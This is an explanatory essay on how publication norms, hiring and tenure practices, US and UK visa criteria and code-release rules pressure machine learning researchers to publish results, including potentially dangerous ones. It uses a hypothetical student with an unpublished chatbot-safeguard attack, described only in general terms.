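arXiv has recently made some papers harder to post, though for reasons unrelated to misuse. On October 31, 2025, its computer science section announced that surveys, which review existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, must pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them. *Attention Authors*, arXiv's notice (2025), set out the change. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. According to the HKUST Library, arXiv explained that generative AI had made papers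 fast and easy to write, above all those without new results. Singh (2025) reports that arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025 and that its rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023.

The new rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers. A student can still post a paper on a new chatbot attack this week, but a colleague who has written a survey of such attacks, or an argument against publishing them, must first get it accepted elsewhere. arXiv has since become an independent nonprofit, according to a banner on its page *Article statistics for 2025*, but this didn't change what authors may post.

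arXiv keeps the papers it has posted, and ICLR, which compares its own archive to arXiv's, tells authors that they cannot delete their submissions. A student who posts too early therefore can't take the paper back, while one who posts too late may lose some credit but can still publish.

NeurIPS tells researchers who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures, which can mean giving the owner time to fix it. Reviewers can also refer a paper to an ethics committee, and in extreme cases the programme chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. But NeurIPS doesn't move its March 1 cut-off for an author who waited 90 days for a company to repair its chatbot, and the ICML and ICLR rules on recent work make no such allowance either. The author can describe the wait in ICLR's optional ethics statement, but the paper will still carry the later date.

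## How much do papers count in admissions, hiring and promotion?

A missing paper matters to a researcher because the people who decide whether to admit, hire or promote her read her publication list. Few written rules require them to count papers. They do so partly because the true impact of research, as ICLR's chairs note, often becomes visible only years later, and they need some evidence before then.

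### From admission to a first job

Doctoral programmes normally ask applicants for a degree, grades, a statement of purpose and letters from people who know their work. A publication is usually optional. Many applicants in machine learning believe they need one anyway, but this belief rests mostly on anecdotes and results that applicants post online. Applicants with many papers may be the most likely to post. Universities rarely say how many papers their new students had.

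Many beginners are trying to publish. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for the ACL conferences, received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of them came from authors with no available publication record. Some of those papers were spam, and nobody knows how many of the authors wanted a place on a doctoral programme.

A first accepted paper can now allow researchers to submit more papers to some conferences. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* let researchers submit only one paper to this computer vision conference if none of its authors has had a paper accepted at a listed venue. ICLR has a similar limit. The limit doesn't affect a student who writes with an experienced supervisor, but a group of newcomers who withhold their first good result may have to wait longer before they can submit more than one paper.

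To graduate, a student usually has to write a dissertation that satisfies her examiners. Computer scientists often say that three papers are enough for one, though this custom varies by supervisor. Many Chinese universities have also made publication a condition of the degree. In February 2020, China's education and science ministries advised universities against requiring students to have papers in the Science Citation Index, a database of journals. That guidance fits machine learning poorly, because the field's main papers appear at conferences. Computer science departments in China often use a list from the China Computer Federation, which grades conferences and journals A, B or C and gives NeurIPS and ICML an A. If a department requires one A-grade paper, a student who withholds her only one delays her degree.

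Many students go on to company internships. Meta's advertisements for research interns have commonly listed first-author papers at conferences such as NeurIPS among the preferred qualifications, along with grants, fellowships and patents. Recruiters can still take someone without these qualifications, but applicants can infer that their competitors will probably have them.

### Faculty posts and tenure

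Universities advertising for an assistant professor typically ask for a doctorate, a CV, research and teaching statements and several recommendation letters. They want evidence of excellent research but seldom say how many papers a candidate needs. The rules for tenure, the permanent post a professor can get after about six years, are similarly vague about quantity and give heavy weight to letters from outside experts.

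Where a candidate trained also matters a lot. Aaron Clauset, Samuel Arbesman and Daniel Larremore studied nearly 19,000 North American professors in computer science, business and history for *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks* (2015). A quarter of the institutions had trained 71% to 86% of the tenure-track faculty, depending on the field. Students at the leading departments may also publish more, so this doesn't prove that committees look at the university's name instead of the papers.

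It is harder to say how many papers someone needs to be hired as a new professor of machine learning. Anyone can count the papers of the people who got the jobs, but departments don't release the CVs of those they turned down, and we would need both to judge how much the papers mattered. If successful candidates had ten papers on average and unsuccessful ones had nine, the extra paper probably made little difference.

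Universities have their own reasons to want papers. CSRankings, a widely used ranking of computer science departments, counts professors' papers at selected conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, and divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Institutions also advertise their totals. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, 94 in the main programme and 16 in workshops. Aarhus University, in *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers*, described its total as part of a "major research milestone". A professor who withholds a paper therefore also reduces the department's total, though one paper makes little difference to a total as large as MCML's.

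### What one paper is worth as the total rises

The number of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. The ICLR figures come from ICLR (2026) and the ICLR chairs' retrospective. ICML's 2026 figures come from ICML (2026), and its 2025 figures come from an organisers' email reproduced in an online discussion, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* NeurIPS published its own figures for 2025, and *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) gives the number of papers accepted this year.

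| Conference | Submitted 2025 | Accepted 2025 | Submitted 2026 | Accepted 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 11,603 | 3,704 (32%) | 19,525 | 5,355 (27%) |
| ICML | 12,107 | 3,260 (27%) | 24,661 | 6,552 (27%) |
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 5,290 (25%) | — | 7,896 |

Together the three conferences accepted 12,254 papers in 2025 and 19,803 in 2026, an increase of about 62%. A student with three papers in 2025 would need nearly five in 2026 for the same share of the total. ICML accepted 434 papers in 2017, about a fifteenth of its 2026 total, and the first NeurIPS proceedings, in 1987, contained 90.

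ICML's acceptance rate has hardly changed, from 26% in 2017 to 27% in 2026. About three submissions are still rejected for each one accepted, so an acceptance gives a committee roughly as much information as before about how the work compares with other submissions. But it distinguishes a job applicant less, because more of the other applicants have an accepted paper too. How much less depends on the number of applicants. If the number of researchers has grown as fast as the number of papers, the average candidate has no more papers than before, and only the number of applications has grown.

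The next increase may be larger. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, puts submissions to ICLR's 2027 conference at 60,000, three times the 2026 figure, even though ICLR had just limited submissions per author. Reviewers may not have to read them all, because when an author exceeds the limit, ICLR chooses the excess papers at random and rejects them.

ICLR received 68% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 but had only 18% more reviewers. Tired or inexperienced reviewers give less reliable scores, and ICML's organisers point out that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Those extra papers then tire the reviewers further. A committee that counts papers is therefore partly counting how many times each candidate submitted.

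### Prolific authors and papers written with AI

ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions. Its chairs find it hard to imagine how anyone could contribute meaningfully to that many papers, but they didn't set the limit lower because junior researchers in large groups can't always control which papers their supervisor joins. CVPR's limit is 25 and STOC's is five. In 2026, fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers. Many of them had acceptance rates well below average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted, so these authors explain little of the growth.

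Less serious practices inflate many more CVs. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme. ICLR's chairs worry that their limit on newcomers will lead experienced researchers to offer "gift authorships", joining papers to which they contributed nothing. Author lists can also be long. Sokolov and Kogan found ten or more authors on 7% of NeurIPS papers and 14% of ICLR papers. Among papers about AI agents, the shares were 21% and 42% respectively. Each author can list such a paper on a CV, so withholding it deprives at least ten people of an entry.

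AI has made papers much easier to write. ICLR's chairs blame it for "paper-shaped objects" from users who cannot verify the claims in them. They say competition for jobs also pushes established researchers to produce more with AI. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Some of these were excellent, but ICLR rejected a quarter of them without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of its programme committee. Sokolov and Kogan report that NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 submissions to its position paper track after checking for AI-written text.

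Besides poor papers, hiring committees may have to judge papers that are correct and valuable but reveal almost nothing about their authors. STOC's organisers expect authors to submit AI-generated solutions to important open problems without being able to explain them. They have responded by asking authors for a video and posting every submission publicly under its authors' names, so anyone who submits there discloses the result whether or not the conference accepts it.

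Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, model how cheap papers and superficial reviews could feed each other. Authors choose between research aimed at getting accepted and riskier exploratory research, while reviewers choose between careful reading and a quick judgement from surface signs. If y is the share of quick reviews, the advantage of writing for acceptance is

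D(y) = α + βy

In the case that worries them, α is negative, so exploration is the better strategy when every review is careful. β is positive, so writing for acceptance becomes more rewarding as the share of quick reviews, y, rises. It becomes the better strategy once y passes −α/β. With invented values of −1 for α and 2.5 for β, that happens when 40% of reviews are quick. Reviewers face a similar threshold, since having many more papers to review makes careful reading more tiring. The field can then settle into either exploration with careful reviews or writing for acceptance with quick ones, and an author or reviewer who changes alone gains nothing.

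The model doesn't establish that machine learning has crossed the threshold. The best evidence on reviewers' behaviour is mixed. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML in which the organisers banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited use. In a later survey, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using one. The policy a reviewer worked under made almost no difference to scores or final decisions, though the comparison may have missed an effect because so many reviewers broke the ban.

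If papers become easier to produce, a researcher who withholds a result can replace the missing paper sooner, and a committee that no longer trusts long publication lists will care less about its absence. But her competitors can also lengthen their lists faster, and a committee that still counts papers will notice that hers is shorter.

### A student and a professor

Suppose the student who found a way past chatbots' safeguards has a year left and three papers, two of them accepted. The third, on the attack, is ready in October, and she is considering keeping it private for good.

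A student with three papers who withholds one loses a third of her record on a simple count. A tenured professor with 60 papers who withheld the same one would lose less than 2%, and would keep his job and salary either way. The student's loss also depends on how many papers employers expect. If they shortlist people with two good papers, she loses little, but if they look for three, nobody will read the rest of her application.

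Delaying a paper hurts her less than never publishing it, but more than it hurts the professor, who can submit again the following year. She can submit to ICML in January and, if ICML rejects the paper, to NeurIPS in the spring. With a one-in-four chance each time, the probability that one of them accepts it before she leaves is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. If she holds it until April, only NeurIPS remains and the probability drops to 25%. For a stronger paper with an even chance each time, it drops from 75% to 50%. These figures treat the two decisions as independent, which overstates a weak paper's chances, since the second set of reviewers may dislike it for the same reasons.

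The average acceptance rate may also understate her chances. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions from ICLR in 2026, many presumably after bad reviews, and ICLR accepted 39% of the papers that stayed until a decision. If she wants a faculty post, though, neither conference will decide in time. Departments read applications in the winter, when she could show them only a preprint, and posting one would disclose the attack.

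The professor may still want the paper for a promotion or a prize. If he wrote it with this student, it makes up 2% of his publications but a third of hers, so he should consider her loss before deciding to withhold it. A foreign-born student may also need the paper for a visa application.

### Judging people without counting

Employers can also judge candidates by setting a programming test, asking them to debug a training run or watching them work as interns, none of which requires a publication. Anthropic has encouraged applicants to put independent research, blog posts and open-source software at the top of their CVs. That helps people without papers, but describing a dangerous method in a blog post discloses it as surely as publishing it in a paper. Tests and internships are therefore better substitutes for papers when a researcher is withholding something.

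The student's supervisor can also help by writing a letter that says she has an important unpublished result, why she is withholding it and how much of the work was hers. Readers who know the supervisor may believe it, so these letters most help students of famous professors, who probably need the help least. Other readers will remember that supervisors praise most of their students, and they can't check the claim unless she shows them the paper in confidence, which would mean trusting several strangers with it.

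Some reformers want committees to read a few papers instead of counting them all. Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider (2015) proposed this for the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science departments. Their paper, *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, recommends that committees concentrate on one or two publications when hiring and three to five when promoting. The US National Science Foundation already limits grant applicants to ten products in their biographical sketch, and accepts data sets and software as well as papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add more equations because they impress reviewers.

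If a committee reads only the student's best two papers and the chatbot attack is her third best, she loses nothing by withholding it. If the attack is her best work, she may lose more than if the committee counted papers, because it now judges her on her second and third best. This could happen fairly often, since dangerous results are often striking. The National Science Foundation's rule shows the limit of such reforms, because it requires every listed product to be citable and accessible, so a private result can't be listed.

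There is little evidence that these reforms have changed who gets hired. A committee can adopt the policy and still glance at the length of an applicant's publication list, and its members may not know how much this influenced them. Researchers could test the effect convincingly by giving the same applications to two sets of judges, one with full publication lists and the other with only a few chosen papers, and comparing the shortlists. Even if the shortlists differed, a department that reformed alone would change its students' incentives very little, because most of them will apply for jobs elsewhere.

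## Do immigration rules push foreign-born researchers to publish?

Most leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, about 63% had taken their first degree abroad, including 38% in China. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and the count leaves out people who had stopped publishing. In US government surveys, more than half of workers with doctorates in computer science and mathematics were born abroad.

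Many foreign-born researchers need a visa to stay, and several visa routes require an outstanding record, which applicants most familiarly prove with papers and citations. No study seems to have tested whether visa rules have led anyone to publish a dangerous result, so the link is inferred from incentives. How strong it is depends on what other evidence the rules accept.

### Which routes judge the applicant's record?

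The usual work visa for graduates, the H-1B, doesn't require publications. It covers jobs that typically need specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. The law generally allows only 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). A lottery chooses among the applicants. The National Law Review suggests that some people who lose the lottery could apply for an EB-1 green card, which gives permanent residence and depends on the applicant's achievements.

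Three immigration routes use a checklist. The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability, the EB-1A is a green card for people at the very top of their field, and the EB-1B is a green card for outstanding professors and researchers. An applicant can file for an EB-1A without an employer, as Dartmouth's *Employment-Based Categories* explains, but only an employer can file for an EB-1B. The table combines the University of Arizona's list for the O-1A with the regulations for the two green cards. The threshold is three of ten criteria for the EB-1A, according to Fermilab, a US national laboratory, and two of six for the EB-1B, according to the consultancy EY.

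| Criterion | O-1A (3 of 8) | EB-1A (3 of 10) | EB-1B (2 of 6) | Does it lean on public work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly articles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original contributions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, through citations and experts' letters |
| Judging others' work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, since published authors get most invitations |
| Published material about the applicant's work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
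| Prizes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Membership of selective associations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Critical role at a distinguished organisation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High pay | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Artistic exhibitions | No | Yes | No | Irrelevant to most researchers |
| Commercial success in the performing arts | No | Yes | No | Irrelevant to most researchers |

A major international award such as a Nobel Prize can replace the three criteria for an O-1A or EB-1A. Reviewing papers for a conference counts as judging others' work, so a researcher can meet that criterion without revealing anything about her own results. The EB-1B has no criterion for high pay or a critical role, which makes it the hardest of the three categories for a company scientist who doesn't publish.

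Officials assess O-1A and EB-1A applications in two steps, according to JD Supra. They first check whether the applicant has evidence for three criteria, then decide whether all the evidence together shows outstanding achievement compared with others in the field. An applicant with a few papers and some reviewing can pass the first step and still fail the second.

### An academic and an engineer

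A hypothetical assistant professor has 40 papers and 4,000 citations, reviews for NeurIPS and earns an ordinary university salary. She meets the EB-1A criteria for scholarly articles and judging. For a third, she can claim original contributions of major significance, using her citations and letters from experts who have built on her work. Withholding one typical paper would hardly change her case, but withholding the result she is best known for might leave her with only two criteria.

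Her 4,000 citations don't guarantee success at the second step. AAO Explorer (2026), a website that summarises immigration appeals, describes a May 2026 decision on a machine learning scientist with 3,119 citations and more than 60 peer reviews. Officials accepted that he met the criteria for articles, original contributions, judging and high pay, but the appeals office found too little evidence that he was at the top of his field.

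An engineer who runs the training of a frontier lab's main model could meet three criteria even if he hasn't published since he joined in 2021. He can meet the high-pay criterion with salary surveys showing that he earns far more than most people in his occupation, and the critical-role criterion with a letter from the lab explaining why it depends on him. His older papers can meet a third, because the rule on scholarly articles doesn't require recent ones. If he has no papers at all, he can review for a conference or use patents and letters to claim an original contribution.

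The second step is harder for him. An EB-1A applicant must show sustained national or international acclaim, and few people outside the lab know what he did. A colleague's letter can describe his work, but officials may give more weight to a letter from someone independent. The University of Texas at Austin's *Outstanding Professor/ Researcher Checklist*, written for the EB-1B, calls for letters from people not closely associated with the applicant. Such people can seldom vouch for a secret training method. The lab could help without revealing the method by naming him in a technical report or letting him give a talk.

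The engineer therefore has a plausible case without recent papers, though publishing would help. Applicants can also submit other evidence when a criterion doesn't fit their occupation. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent* (2022) announced examples of this "comparable evidence" for O-1A applicants in science and technology. One example in the government's policy manual is presenting work at a major trade show in place of scholarly articles. This helps people in industry, but a trade show talk is still a public disclosure.

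### When valuable work stays inside one company

An applicant for an EB-2 green card needs an advanced degree or exceptional ability, and normally also a job offer and a test of whether American workers are available. The national interest waiver removes the last two requirements. Officials decide whether to grant it by asking three questions rather than using a checklist of achievements: whether the proposed work has substantial merit and national importance, whether the applicant is well placed to advance it, and whether waiving the requirements would benefit the country on balance.

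Applicants whose work belongs to an employer can find it hard to show that it has national importance. Visalytics' *Machine Learning Engineer* summarises a failed appeal from February 2025 by an engineer who proposed to build AI models for video content safety and to make AI systems more robust and fair. He presented this as work on AI safety, but officials thought it mainly served his employer's products. In another case Visalytics summarises, an applicant had submitted peer-reviewed papers, and his work earned his employer an estimated $20 million a year. He still lost because he hadn't shown that the work mattered more widely, so publishing isn't enough by itself.

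Some successful applicants had fairly modest academic records. According to Visalytics, one had 11 peer-reviewed publications, 75 citations, 19 completed peer reviews, patents and federal research funding. Another had 16 papers and 178 citations. These few cases can't show how much each paper contributed, and appeals only include people officials had already refused. But a published method that other companies use is easier to present as nationally important than a secret one that makes money for a single firm. The waiver may therefore reward disclosure more than the EB-1A does, since a waiver applicant's high pay can't make up for a lack of wider benefit.

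### Whom do the rules leave exposed?

A new graduate usually lacks the professor's long record and the engineer's pay and position. Suppose the student with the chatbot attack was born in India and wants to stay in the United States. She has three papers, a small stipend and no critical role. She can meet two EB-1A criteria with her papers and some reviewing, as an AI researcher did in a December 2024 decision reproduced by MeritDraft. That researcher also claimed membership of selective associations, but the appeals office found that the associations didn't require outstanding achievements and dismissed the appeal.

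The attack might be the student's only claim to an original contribution of major significance, which would be her third criterion. If she keeps it private for good, she may have to find another. But even with the paper, she would probably fail the comparison with leaders in the field, so she is likely to need several more years of work more than this one result. She is under pressure to build a record quickly, and a researcher who withholds several results over those years will feel that pressure much more than one who withholds a single paper.

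A short delay in publishing hurts a foreign-born researcher's immigration case less than it might hurt her job search, because she can apply for an EB-1A or a waiver at any time of year. The delay matters more if her permission to stay is about to run out. Citations also take time to accumulate, so a paper she publishes six months late may have few when she applies.

A foreign-born researcher who finds a fault in chatbots could gather evidence for immigration officials without publishing her method. If she warns three chatbot companies and they repair the fault, each could write a letter confirming that her report led to the repair. The companies are independent of her and have seen the method. Officials would still have to accept that the contribution was of major significance, and companies may be reluctant to acknowledge a weakness in writing.

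Indian researchers have an extra reason to seek an EB-1. The law limits how many green cards people born in any one country can receive each year, which creates very long queues for Indians in the EB-2 category, including those with a national interest waiver. Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Provides New Guidance for EB-1 Eligibility Criteria* notes that EB-1 applicants can usually get green cards much sooner. A record strong enough for an EB-1 can therefore save an Indian researcher years of waiting, even if she already has an employer willing to sponsor her.

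### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump issued a proclamation imposing a $100,000 payment on certain H-1B petitions. Guidance the following month exempted people already in the country who were changing from another status, such as a student visa. The payment therefore fell mainly on employers hiring from abroad, and a student finishing a doctorate at an American university could usually avoid it.

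Courts have since blocked the fee twice. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged it, CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed. Trump extended the requirement in September anyway. On September 30 a second judge, Haywood Gilliam, barred the agencies from enforcing the original or extended version until they follow the required rulemaking procedures, according to IANS.

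The government is also making a separate attempt that does follow those procedures. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit, including those for people with advanced American degrees. Universities are exempt from the limit, so they wouldn't pay the fee for researchers they hire, but a company that wanted to hire the student after graduation would. If the proposal takes effect, it would give new graduates a reason to stay in academia, where papers count most, or to qualify for an O-1A.

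An employer facing a six-figure fee will naturally consider the O-1A, which has no lottery and does not carry the fee. EB-1A and waiver petitions substitute less directly because a green card takes longer, and someone abroad may need a visa to start work while waiting. The law firm Klasko still describes both as attractive while the ordinary employer-sponsored route has long delays.

Applicants respond to changes like these. Immigration Impact reported that more scientists and engineers used the O-1A and the waiver after the government explained in January 2022 how they could qualify. Early figures in the Institute for Progress' *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process* suggest that waiver petitions more than doubled. These increases make it likely that an expensive H-1B would push more people toward routes that depend on their records, but they don't show how many people the 2025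 fee moved, and they show even less about whether those people published more.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom's Global Talent visa also rewards achievement, but specialist organisations play a larger part in judging it. In 2025, researchers could apply through bodies such as the Royal Society, while people in digital technology applied through Tech Nation. A researcher with a suitable university post or a recognised fellowship could get a faster endorsement. Her papers still mattered because they had helped her win it, but she didn't have to prove their importance again.

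The technology route had to suit people who build products. Applicants needed to show that they were leaders or potential leaders in the field and to meet two of four other criteria: innovation, recognition for work outside their main job, significant contributions to a technology company, and academic research. The frontier-lab engineer could try to qualify without research papers, through innovation and his contribution to the company. He would still need letters from established experts, so extreme secrecy could hurt him in Britain too. A young researcher with neither a senior role nor a fellowship would again depend more on her published work.

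### Bought papers and citations

Researchers can also buy parts of a publication record. Anna Abalkina (2023), in *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill*, examined about 1,000 offers from a Russian business that sold places on the author lists of forthcoming papers. She traced more than 400 published papers that may have come from it. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*, invented a scientist and paid $300 for 50 citations to his work.

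Neither study shows that the customers wanted visas, and many could have been seeking jobs, degrees or promotion. But some consultancies advertise "profile building" to EB-1A applicants, offering to help them obtain articles, awards and invitations to review. This can be ordinary career advice or something close to fraud, and nobody has reliable figures on how common each is.

Bought papers usually contain nothing new, so they reveal nothing dangerous. But officials' response to them could make researchers less willing to withhold dangerous results. Purdue University already warns EB-1B applicants that normal academic activity isn't enough and that they must show more impact than their peers. If officials come to distrust routine papers and small citation counts, applicants will need results that attract wide attention, such as an easy way to bypass the safeguards of several popular chatbots.

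## Must authors release code, data and models?

The leading machine learning conferences encourage authors to release their code but rarely require it. Researchers now often release code, data or models along with a paper. Each of these lets readers do more with the result, so a researcher who worries about misuse has to decide separately whether to release each one.

### What each file adds to a paper

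Code means the programs that ran the experiments. Training data are the examples a model learned from. Model weights are the numbers the model learned, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without training it.

Suppose the student with the chatbot attack trained a small language model to write messages that get past chatbots' safeguards. With only her paper, a skilled reader would have to write the programs, collect examples and train a model. Her code and data would save him the first two steps, and with her model's weights he could start attacking chatbots the same day. The same files would save chatbot companies just as much work when they test their repairs.

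Researchers can often reproduce a paper's results without its authors' code. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Edward Raff reproduced 63.4% of 255 papers by writing the programs from scratch.

Model weights are especially risky to release. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, stresses that nobody can reverse a release and that anyone, however malicious or careless, can then use the weights. Users may also discover new abilities in a model through further training or better prompts, so a model that seemed harmless at release may turn out to be dangerous.

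### What the rules require

The table compares the three big conferences with *Nature*. Its sources are the author instructions for NeurIPS (2026), ICML (2026) and ICLR, and *Our Code Policy* from *Nature*'s publisher, Springer Nature.

| Venue | Is code required? | What else must authors provide? | Accepted reasons for withholding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | No, but encouraged | A completed checklist and some way to reproduce or verify the results | Any proper justification, unless code is central to the contribution |
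| ICML 2026 | No, but its availability counts in decisions | A discussion of risks directly associated with the work | None needed |
| ICLR 2027 | No, but encouraged | Statements on reproducibility and ethics are optional | None needed |
| *Nature* | Yes, for peer review, and normally for readers | A statement on whether and how others can get the code | Privacy, legal or ethical concerns |

One of the 16 questions on the NeurIPS checklist is whether the authors provide open access to their data and code, and the conference rejects any paper that omits the checklist. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer, and reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to it, as with a new benchmark. The datasets track is stricter. NeurIPS (2026) requires the data and code by the paper deadline, though it makes allowances for data that an institution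 keeps under restricted access for ethical reasons.

These exceptions make it easier for the student to withhold her code than her method. Every NeurIPS paper must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", and a paper about a new algorithm should make clear how to reproduce it. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will react badly if authors answer "no" to the question about reproducibility. If the student leaves out a crucial step of the attack, she needs to offer some other way to verify her results, such as letting registered researchers use her model.

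The checklist also asks authors who release high-risk models or data what safeguards they have put in place against misuse, and suggests access restrictions and safety filters. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and to explain their decisions. ICLR's optional ethics statement can cover "potentially harmful insights".

A researcher may want reviewers to see her code without making it public. This won't work at ICML, which publishes the supplementary files of accepted papers. ICLR also publishes code that authors upload with a submission, but they can instead post a link visible only to the reviewers and the area chairs supervising them. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep code confidential.

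Authors who submit to *Nature* agree to make all relevant new code freely available, and those who can't must state any conditions for access. *Supporting open science practices*, also from Springer Nature, requires a statement even when legal or ethical concerns prevent sharing.

### Did the checklists make authors more open?

In 2019 NeurIPS began a reproducibility programme consisting of a policy encouraging authors to submit code, a checklist, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to repeat the results of accepted papers. Joelle Pineau and the other organisers reported that about half of accepted papers had code in 2018 and nearly three-quarters in 2019. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a broader checklist, based partly on the earlier one, that added questions about ethics.

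To study the longer trend, Coakley and colleagues used language models to read 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They set aside theoretical papers and checked each of the remaining 52,328 for seven items: pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), open code, open datasets, the split between training and test data, the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings.

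| Share of experimental papers with | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open code | 13% | 69% |
| Open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| At least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |

The checklists seem to have contributed little to this. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast each item was spreading at each conference before and after the organisers introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The pace increased in only 15 of 35 cases, which is no better than chance. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code rose by about five percentage points a year both before and after. The main exception was that NeurIPS authors began to describe their hardware much more often. The study could not control for the possibility that authors may choose conferences partly for their rules. But if custom drives openness more than rules do, an exemption in the rules will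 relieve only part of the pressure to release.

The study also estimates that the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% to 64%. This figure is much less certain than the trends in the table. It relies on an earlier study whose authors reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of papers with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only open data, which gives

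0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

But the samples are small, with six successes in seven attempts (86%) and five in 15 (33%). The count of papers with open code may include some with broken links or incomplete code, because the language model checked only whether there was a link.

### Industry papers

Papers with industry authors included less documentation than purely academic ones until 2017, but more from 2018 onward. Over the whole period, Coakley and colleagues made 378 comparisons, one for each item at each conference in each year. Industry papers did better in 200, academic papers did better in 177, and one was a tie, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

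The share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly research that resembles academic work, or whose code no longer gives them a competitive advantage. That would explain why the remaining industry papers are well documented, but it would also mean that the most valuable results never reach the conferences. The data can't confirm this because they cover only published papers. The number of papers at the five conferences also grew tenfold over the decade, so companies could lose share while publishing as much as before.

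### AlphaFold 3

The best-known dispute over withheld code concerned AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described in *Nature* in May 2024. The previous version, whose code DeepMind had released, predicted the shapes of proteins. The new one also predicted how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. The paper came with pseudocode but no code or weights. Researchers could use the model only on a website, which restricted them to non-commercial work, a short list of small molecules and, at first, ten predictions a day.

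More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter of protest. They complained mainly about reproducibility, because they could not test the model on a large scale or build on it. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

DeepMind's reasons were partly commercial. Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs, and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told *Nature*'s news team that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's business. On biosecurity, DeepMind said it had consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks and benefits. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said biosecurity is one of the things the journal considers when it decides whether authors may withhold code.

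Soon after the protest began, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024 it published the code and offered the weights, for non-commercial use only, to academics who applied. This answered most of the complaint about reproducibility. The terms also suggest that the company cared more about commerce than biosecurity, because they exclude drug companies, which compete with Isomorphic and are unlikely to make weapons. Still, the application process lets Google turn away suspicious users.

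By then Baidu, the start-up Chai Discovery and others had released similar models. Competitors had learned a good deal from the published description about how to build one, so withholding the files delayed them by only a few months.

### Do authors lose credit for withholding files?

Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers mark down papers that withhold something for safety reasons, and conferences' review guidelines differ. NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection. ICML (2026) lists "inadequate reproducibility" among the reasons to reject a paper, but also wants reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms. An author who explains that her code is too dangerous to release could therefore be rewarded for her openness but marked down for poor reproducibility. IJCAI (2026) doesn't strictly require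 code, but says it can distinguish between papers by the effort needed to reproduce them.

Papers can be accepted without open code, as 31% of the experimental papers in Coakley and colleagues' 2024 sample were. Some readers are stricter than the rules, though. In Simply Statistics' *Statisticians and computer scientists* (2013), an academic describes mentally crossing off any paper on a job applicant's CV that proposes a new algorithm without software. That is one person's policy from a time when few papers came with code, and a paper without code stands out more now.

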